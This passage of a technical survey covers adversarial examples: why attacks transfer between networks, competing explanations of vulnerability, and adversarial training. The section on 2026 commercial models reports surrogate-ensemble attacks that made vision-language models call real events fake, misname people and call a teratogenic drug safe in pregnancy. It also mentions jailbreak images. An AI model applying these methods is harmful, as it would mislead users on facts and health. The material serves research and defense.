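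An untargeted attack only has to leave the region where the network gives the correct label, and the edge of that region was in a similar place for all five networks. A targeted attack has to reach the region for one particular wrong label, and those regions varied much more between networks. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels on a flat slice through the space of images around one photograph. Each network gave at most 21 of its 1,000 possible labels anywhere on the slice, and far from the photograph even closely related networks gave different labels.

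Their remedy was to attack several surrogates together. If pᵢ(t) is the probability that surrogate i gives the target label t for the altered picture, the attacker minimizes

−log( α₁p₁(t) + α₂p₂(t) + … + αₖpₖ(t) ),

where the weights α add up to 1. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one surrogate does little for the others, so the search favors changes that work on several. With four surrogates and equal weights, the chosen label transferred to the fifth network in 11% to 46% of cases. Untargeted attacks became almost perfect, leaving the fifth network with an accuracy of at most 6%.

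Success rates ranged from 11% to 46%, probably because some targets were more similar to the surrogates than others. Three of the five networks were versions of the same design, ResNet. When the target was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, and the success rate was 38% to 46%. The other two targets did not share a design with any surrogate, and the rates were 24% and 11%.

Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labeling service, without training a surrogate on its answers. They judged that 76% of the images built on four surrogates received irrelevant labels and 18% received labels close to the target, compared with 57% and 2% of the images built on a single network. A photograph of a pug, altered to be classified as "sea lion", received labels including "sea seal" and "ocean".

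### Shared directions

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both transfer and adversarial examples in general to models' linear behavior. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives a simple example, two logistic regression models trained on different images to tell 3s from 7s. They end up with similar weights, so nearly the same pattern of brighter and darker pixels fools both.

This explanation fits large networks less well. Liu and colleagues found that attacks transferred between five such networks even though, on most photographs, the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another, so the best direction for attacking one was not the best for another.

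The two findings are compatible if each network has many harmful directions and shares some of them with other networks. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many there are. By the straight-line approximation, a perturbation of a given length raises the loss most when it points along the gradient. Suppose a mistake requires only a fraction α of that maximum rise. The perturbation can then point well away from the gradient, and the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that all reach the required rise is

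k = 1/α², rounded down,

or the number of pixels if that is smaller. If 15% of the maximum is enough, there are 44 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. They found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the first network, of which 24.87 also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type more often used for images, they found an average of only 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred. The usual figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from one pair of small networks that classify digits.

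They also measured the distance between the boundaries. In the direction of an attack, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original digit in L2 distance, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation about 20% longer than needed to cross the first boundary was therefore typically enough to cross both, which fits the jump in Szegedy and colleagues' results when they enlarged their perturbations.

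Some perturbations work on several models without being computed from any model. Tramèr and colleagues calculated the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each digit toward the average of the other class. The shift left a faint trace of the other digit, but people could still read the original. It cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39%, of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. At least part of transfer therefore comes from the data, which fits the idea that models learn the same predictive but fragile patterns.

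But two accurate models can be equally fragile and share no attacks. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an artificial example, in which they gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this signal, because neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits. A quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. A tiny perturbation fooled each model, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. Before the pixels were changed, more than 60% of attacks had transferred.

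### Attacks on internal values

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) looked for a general reason why some attacks on one model don't work on others. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its score as w · φ(x). A second network can compute the same scores from a rotated version of that list if its weights are rotated to match. Any altered input then has the same effect on both networks.

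If an attacker instead adds δ directly to the list of internal numbers, the first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If Q is random, the second score is as likely to move away from the attacker's goal as toward it. For the strongest attack on the first network, the average size of the effect on the second is only about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first, or about 1.2% when H is 4,096.

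Experiments were consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten identical image classifiers from different random starting points, and attacks on pixels transferred well between them, while attacks on internal layers mostly did not. The theory also offers an explanation for earlier results on vision-language models (language models that accept pictures). Two studies in 2024 had found that pictures optimized to make one such model comply with harmful requests rarely worked on others. In many of these systems, a separate image encoder turns the picture into internal numbers and passes them to the language model, so Gupta and colleagues treat the picture as closer to a change in internal values than to ordinary input. They found that such attacks can transfer when the models' internal representations are similar enough.

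### Commercial models in 2026

Attacks that change what a vision-language model recognizes in a picture transfer much better than attacks on its refusals. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used deliberately old methods to show this. Their surrogates were several public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into embeddings and gives a picture an embedding similar to that of its caption. They looked for the altered picture x that maximizes

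Σ similarity( fᵢ(x), fᵢ(target) ),

where fᵢ is the embedding from surrogate i and the target is another picture or a piece of text. They ran projected gradient descent for 15,000 steps, usually with a budget of 8/255, and applied random changes to the picture along the way so that the attack wouldn't depend on exact pixels.

In one test, they altered photographs of eight historical events toward the text "fake news" and asked six models whether each event was real. In another, they altered photographs of ten public figures toward one another, in 90 combinations, and asked who was shown. The last column counts every answer that did not name the right person.

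| Model | Event called fake | Named the chosen person | Failed to name the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The Gemini row combines two versions of the model. GPT and Claude were left out of the second test because they refuse to identify people.)

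The gap between the last two columns reflects the known difference between untargeted and targeted attacks. The budget also matters a great deal, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the chosen person. Images with printed words were harder to attack, probably because the models read text well. The researchers needed a budget of 32/255 to disguise a package of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, as a prenatal supplement. At that budget, five of six models said every time that it was safe in pregnancy.

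Zhang and colleagues chose many of their pictures and targets by hand, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on an arbitrary pair. But a real attacker can also choose the picture and target, and can test several versions privately before posting one.

Tests with other pairs of pictures usually give lower numbers, partly because of stricter scoring. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a common scoring method. The model under attack captions both the altered picture and the target picture, a second model rates how similar the captions are, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports results with a threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, an earlier method called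 M-Attack succeeded on 22.4% of pairs against GPT-4o but only 2.1% against the newer GPT-5.4. The paper's own attack reached 54.3% against GPT-4o and 17.7% against GPT-5.4.

Newer models are not always harder to fool. M-Attack did slightly better against Claude 4.7 (13.2%) than against Claude 4.6 (9.3%). Attackers have also kept improving their methods. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches parts of the picture as well as the whole, and varies its brightness and color balance during the search. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

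These attacks still depend on the choice of surrogate. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested LLaVA, an open model that uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder. Attacks built on that encoder worked best, while the best attack built on a very different encoder, DINOv2, succeeded only 19.6% of the time. Commercial developers don't usually publish their encoders, but the success of CLIP surrogates suggests that many of these encoders represent pictures in a similar way to CLIP.

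### Do the same pictures fool people?

Perturbations that transfer to commercial models can contain recognizable features of their target. When Zhang and colleagues optimized a random image toward the text "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared, along with fragments of the words. If transferable perturbations partly depict their target, people might respond to them too.

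In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks built on models also work on people. They built perturbations on an ensemble of image classifiers, flashed the altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second, then showed a pattern that interrupted further viewing. Participants had to choose quickly between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so the effect didn't come only from making the picture messier. It was far weaker than the effect on the classifiers.

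Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time pressure in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance. A slight preference remained even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255.

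Someone who finds one photograph of a vase slightly more catlike than another still sees two vases, whereas a classifier may confidently label one of them a cat. The studies therefore suggest that some of the same patterns influence people and networks, but they don't show that people are comparably fragile. They also can't measure the full extent of human vulnerability, because nobody can compute a person's gradient and every perturbation in these experiments was built on a surrogate model.

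## Why do neural networks have this weakness?

Attacks transfer between networks that started from different random weights and learned from different images, so the cause can't be an accident in one network's training. Proposed explanations include the nearly linear arithmetic that networks share, the data, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and the way networks pack information into a limited number of units. Each explanation makes testable predictions, but none has won general agreement so far.

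### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks have this weakness because they behave too linearly. Developers build networks from parts that behave much like straight lines, because such networks are easier to train. One example is the ReLU, a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a network built this way, tiny changes to many pixels add up as they do in a linear classifier. An earlier guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so that the inputs they get wrong lie in tiny pockets scattered among the ones they get right.

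If this explanation is right, adversarial examples should fill broad regions instead of small pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues gradually changed an image of a digit along the direction of the one-step attack and recorded the network's raw scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range.

Different models should also agree on the wrong label, because each resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label in 84.6% of cases. The maxout network agreed less often, in 54.3% of cases, with a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of digits altered by the one-step attack, but its average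 confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep RBF networks well, and they suspected that making a network easy to train conflicts with making it hard to fool.

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", twelve networks averaged together still misread 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole group. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that each network has its own quirks, which should cancel out when many networks are averaged.

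Linearity can't fully explain the weakness, though. If the loss were linear, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and taking several steps would work no better than taking one step of the same total size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, count the success of repeated steps as evidence against the linear account. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison on ImageNet, repeated steps worked far better than a single step.

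Goodfellow and colleagues' own results support this. When they trained a maxout network on attacked digits, its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it was still made of the same nearly linear parts. A stronger attack would have narrowed that gap, but the network's vulnerability clearly depends on which weights training finds as well as on its parts.

Tanay and Griffin offered an alternative, geometric explanation in 2016, which Salvatore and colleagues summarize. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which the training images hardly vary and still classify all of them correctly. But the tilt brings the boundary very close to every image, so an attacker can cross it with a small change in that direction.

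### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that training produces such fragile weights because fragile patterns in the data really do predict the label, so training rewards a classifier for using them.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

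average of y · f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the same holds after the worst allowed perturbation:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature agrees with the correct label on average, but an attacker can change the input so that it no longer does. Suppose ear shape has an average agreement of 0.6 with the label "cat", and an attacker can lower it by 0.1. Ear shape is still useful at 0.5. A faint texture might have an agreement of 0.3 that an attacker can lower by 0.5, to −0.2, so the texture now points to the wrong label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

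Ilyas and colleagues also analyze a model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. The best classifier weights each independent measurement by its average divided by its variance. For example, one measurement might average +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and another +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their weights are then 1 and 40, and a typical positive example scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5. Lowering the first measurement by 0.2 reduces the score to 4.8, but lowering the second by the same amount reduces it to −3. The second measurement gets the larger weight because it is more reliable on ordinary data, and that weight also makes it the better target for an attack. This is also a case of Tanay and Griffin's tilt, since the data hardly vary along the second measurement.

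The central experiment tests whether real perturbations contain patterns of this kind:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign every training image a wrong label by a fixed rule, so that all images of one class get the same wrong label.
3. Perturb each image slightly until the classifier gives it that wrong label.
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on the perturbed images with their wrong labels.
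5. Test the new classifier on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks completely mislabeled. If the rule turns cats into dogs, the set contains faintly perturbed pictures of cats, all labeled "dog". If the perturbations were only quirks of the first classifier, the new classifier could learn nothing true from them. It would learn that things shaped like cats are dogs, and it would do worse than chance on the test.

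It scored 43.7%, when guessing would give 10%. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images, including for a version in which each image got a random wrong label.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

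The fixed rule gives lower test accuracy than random labels but better evidence. Random labels make visible shapes uninformative, while the fixed rule makes them consistently indicate the wrong answer, so anything the classifier learns from them lowers its test accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the fragile patterns. They started with a network that was already robust. For each training image, they built a new picture that produced nearly the same values in the network's last layer before the labels. Each new picture started from an unrelated image, so patterns that the robust network ignores carried no information about the label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy even under attack. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. They trained both classifiers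 the same way, so the difference must come from the data.

This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks that learn from similar data should pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on images perturbed to fool one ResNet-50. Ordinary attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the types that learned most from those images.

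### What the critics found

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on this work, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that commenters, including two who had started out skeptical, reproduced many of the experiments with no failed attempts. The disagreement was mostly about what the results mean.

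The perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features, such as a hint of the target's shape. To check for this leakage, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. Trained on the set with random labels, it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test, so leakage explains part of that result. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the original paper reports 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet.) Trained on the set with the fixed rule, the same classifier reached only 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage doesn't explain the 43.7%.

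*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a training set of unperturbed images with entirely wrong labels can also produce a classifier that works on the original test set, if the labels are a model's own errors. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues describe a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second model trained on such errors learns that green suggests frogs, which is true often enough to help. Wallace's result makes the relabeling experiment less strange, but it fits the claim that a model's mistakes carry information about real patterns.

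The most serious challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The method attacks one network f while ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, keep giving the correct label y. With t as the target label, it minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y).

With the usual budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled f 98.6% of the time, almost as often as projected gradient descent. On a newly trained network, they produced the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A classifier trained on the projected gradient descent perturbations got 23.7% of ordinary test images right. One trained on the new perturbations got only 2.5% right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes with their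 wrong labels.

Some adversarial examples exploit real patterns, and others exploit faults of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the two and calls the second kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues had already written in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs won't be enough while useful but fragile features exist. They also noted that examples stripped of useful patterns stopped transferring to other networks, as their account of transfer predicts.

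Nakkiran's replication also suggests that the preference for fragile patterns reported by Ilyas and colleagues depends on the attack. Under the standard attack, which limits the change to each pixel, the new classifier did better on the shifted, wrong labels (40.4%) than on the correct ones (23.7%), so it had relied more on visible shapes. Under an attack that limits the total L2 size of the change, it did better on the correct labels (33.2%) than on the wrong ones (27.3%), so it had relied more on the fragile patterns.

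Nakkiran also objects that every dataset has non-robust features under the formal definition, because for any robust feature, someone can write down a fragile one that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition is looser than they intended, but argue that their experiment rules out such artificial features, because a classifier trained on them would fail the test.

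### Many dimensions and too little data

Several papers from around 2018 argue that adversarial examples follow from the number of dimensions alone. As an artificial example, suppose each input is a list of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. At least half of all inputs then lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. Inputs have a typical length of √3,072, or about 55, so changing one of these inputs by about 4% is enough to cause an error. To raise that distance from 2.33 to 5, the error rate would have to fall below about three in ten million.

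The theorem is sound, but photographs aren't distributed through pixel space this way, so its numbers don't apply to them. The explanation also doesn't easily account for differences between networks. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers both take 3,072 numbers as input, yet one may have no robust accuracy and the other more than 70%. Salvatore and colleagues therefore doubt that the input dimension is the decisive dimension.

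A related argument is that networks may have too little training data to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification. In their model, the data in each class follow a bell curve, and the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions, according to a summary by Salvatore and colleagues.

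A classifier can be accurate on ordinary images and still be easy to attack if its weights are noisy. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. If the classifier's weights are a single example of the positive class, a new positive image scores about 10,000, give or take 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.07, so an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 × 4.07 × 10,000, or about 20,000. The classifier is then almost always wrong. If the weights are instead the average of ten examples, much of the noise cancels and their average size falls to about 1.5. The attack then lowers the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier is still usually right.

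One example is therefore enough for accuracy but not for robustness. If this account is right, more data should help, and Salvatore and colleagues note that adding artificially generated training images works as a defense. That doesn't show that lack of data is the main cause of the weakness on real images.

Nakkiran constructed a case in which overfitting to wrong labels is plainly a cause. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with pixel values around −1 and +1 and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images until it had memorized almost all the wrong labels failed on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had begun to memorize them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the weakness disappears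 if either the wrong labels or the overfitting is removed.

### More features than neurons

The superposition account explains the weakness by how a network represents features internally. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "contains fur", and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents 5,000 features in that layer, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Turning on one feature then slightly turns on others, which is called interference.

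On ordinary images this does little harm, because few features are active at once and the network can ignore weak signals. Suppose one feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 80 others, and the network ignores any signal below 0.3. If two of the others are fully active, they add 0.2 to the first feature's signal, which is too weak to matter. But an attacker who raises every feature by 0.1 adds 0.1 to that signal directly and another 80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 through the overlaps, for a total of 0.9.

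Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such networks represent more features when each is rarely active, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occur. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Conversely, training the networks on attacked inputs made them represent fewer features per unit, and the average interference in the ordinary networks was about twice that in the robust ones.

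The evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can count its features or set its level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active entries in a much longer list. The autoencoders rebuilt the layers of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacks also increased the number of active entries. In the last layer they measured, the average rose from 126 on ordinary images to 351 under projected gradient descent, but only to 128 under the one-step attack.

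Other changes could make a robust network's values easier to rebuild. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the study did not test for such confounds. They also cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who found that a different measure of the number of features sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the need to guess a network's features by studying its last layer, where each label has a known direction. In their artificial task, every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The researchers can therefore check exactly whether a perturbation has changed the right answer. The network must squeeze k classes into m dimensions. If E is the matrix that does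 the squeezing, and w is the direction for a class, then the best attack from class s to class t is

δ ∝ Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ).

When directions overlap, this attack also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to s or t. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlap.

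A better test removes the overlap between directions. With as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct answer. Attacks also transferred between networks as predicted. When the training data did not determine how the directions were arranged, separately trained networks learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

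Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on real images from CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer before the labels. They measured how far each attack pushed an image toward each uninvolved class and compared this with the overlaps in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. But according to Shi and colleagues, robustness was low and roughly the same at all three widths. A network with ten dimensions for ten labels has little overlap in its last layer and is still easy to fool, so something else must make it vulnerable. That could be superposition in earlier layers, which this method doesn't measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but they haven't shown that it is necessary.

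### How large is the set of "cats"?

Most explanations start from a real image and ask why an error lies so close to it. Salvatore and colleagues instead studied everything that a network would call a cat. For a class c, they define the network's perceptual manifold as

PM(c) = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

the set of all possible images to which the network gives label c with more than 90% confidence. To collect samples, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises p(c | x), keeping every pixel in its valid range, until the confidence passes 90%.

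They measure the dimension of a set of samples in two ways. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, known as the principal components, it is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a dimension of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction. The other measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, which become almost equal in high dimensions. It underestimates large dimensions unless there is a very large number of samples, so the researchers treat its values for networks as lower bounds.

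A standard CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% accuracy and no robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and its samples looked like noise. Natural images of a single class had about 10, or about 20 by the neighbor method. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension had only two distinguishable positions, 20 dimensions would allow about a million combinations, while the number of combinations for 3,060 dimensions would have 922 digits.

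Larger networks gave similar results. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, each set consisted of pictures whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.6 to that of a given caption. These sets had more than 135,000 dimensions, and the figure was about the same for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

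They propose that adversarial examples exist because such a large set passes close to every image. In a simplified model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among D-dimensional images, and the average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, nearly the average squared distance of 512 between two random images. With d = 3,060, the first term is 2. In simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as d grew. That is still far beyond a normal attack, since changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared L2 distance of only about 3. The model shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

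### The test on 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions, and these sets should lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public robustness leaderboard, and both held. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far below 3,060 but still about 25 times the figure for natural images. The average squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell toward zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trends.

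The samples also changed. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples from every class still looked like noise. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples of horses, dogs and deer were recognizable, and the ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

The correlation is clear, but it does not establish causation. None of the networks had been trained to have low-dimensional sets. Training for robustness changes a network in many ways, and a smaller set could be a result of robustness or a side effect of the same training. The direct test would be to train a network to shrink these sets, without showing it any attacked images, and then attack it.

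The way the ratio is measured may also produce part of the result. Each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network that is more than 90% confident about an image stays so when every pixel moves by a small enough amount. The participation ratio therefore measures how the samples spread rather than the dimension of the set, and the samples begin as noise, which spreads in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to make the network classify noise as a "cat", the finished sample is still almost pure noise and the ratio must be close to 3,072. A high ratio then partly restates that the network is easy to fool.

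The fixed 90% threshold is another complication because it is more demanding for robust networks. They are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. The threshold pushes robust networks' samples farther from the starting noise and excludes many real photographs of the class from their sets. Repeating the test with a threshold matched to each network's normal confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

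The sample of networks is also incomplete. The researchers left out networks that hide their gradients, which would have been too slow to sample, and the search failed for one class in each of two other networks.

### Where the explanations disagree

Many of these accounts can be true together. Linearity explains how small changes add up. Fragile patterns in the data explain why training gives large weights to directions that people ignore. Superposition explains how an attack can also use features unrelated to either label. The overall shape that Salvatore and colleagues describe could result from any of these causes.

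These explanations make different predictions about what would help. If scarce data or wrong labels were the main problem, enough clean data would solve it, as in Nakkiran's black and white images. If the main problem is patterns that are useful but fragile, they would remain in the data however many images a developer collected. The relabeling experiment favors the second explanation for CIFAR-10, since the patterns it found also worked on new images.

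If superposition causes this weakness, a network with more room for the same features should be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues' account implies that extra room should help little, because ordinary training would still reward the network for using fragile patterns. The results from the vision transformers with ten dimensions for ten labels fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, but only the last layer of those networks had extra room.

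Ordinary training on the filtered images produced a robust classifier, which is hard to explain if the network's design alone is to blame. Gorton and Lewis's account might still explain this if the filtered images contain fewer features, so that the network has fewer to pack together. Measuring how much the features overlap in a network trained on those images would test this.

Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile features can't explain why the whole set of images that a network classifies confidently is smaller for robust networks. The objection isn't decisive, because when a network doesn't use thousands of faint, fragile features, there are also fewer ways for noise to be classified as a cat. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by shrinking the set while leaving the fragile features in use. Salvatore and colleagues would expect the network to become more robust, while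 Ilyas and colleagues would expect the same attacks to keep working.

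## How robust can models be made, and at what cost?

Developers can try to make a network more robust without knowing why it is fragile. The most successful method so far is adversarial training, in which they attack the network throughout training and make it learn from the images altered by those attacks.

### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the loss on the worst version an attacker is allowed to make:

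minimize over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. On CIFAR-10, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the network's current weights, seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the attacked images, with the original labels.
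4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and discard the attacked images.

The attack must be rerun for every batch because the weights have changed and old perturbations may no longer cause errors. Each training step therefore takes eight gradient calculations instead of one.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although new weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

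The earlier example with two measurements shows how a training step affects fragile features. The weights are 1 and 40, and a typical positive example has measurements of 1 and 0.1. An attacker who lowers both measurements by 0.2 changes them to 0.8 and −0.1, which gives a score of −3.2. To raise that score, training changes each weight in proportion to its measurement, so the first weight goes up and the second goes down. Training on the unaltered example would have raised both weights.

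The attack used in training has to be strong. At large values of ε, networks trained against the one-step attack learned to resist the narrow set of perturbations it produces but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task without adversarial training.

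Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy against an attack that used 100 steps and 20 restarts and could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network did much worse under direct attack, but transferred attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, to 86.0%.

### Defenses that hid the gradient

Many other defenses reported high accuracy under attack in these years, but most failed when they were properly attacked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their papers claimed that the defenses resisted attackers who know the model's weights, but none gave a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which makes adversarial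 examples harder to find but doesn't remove them.

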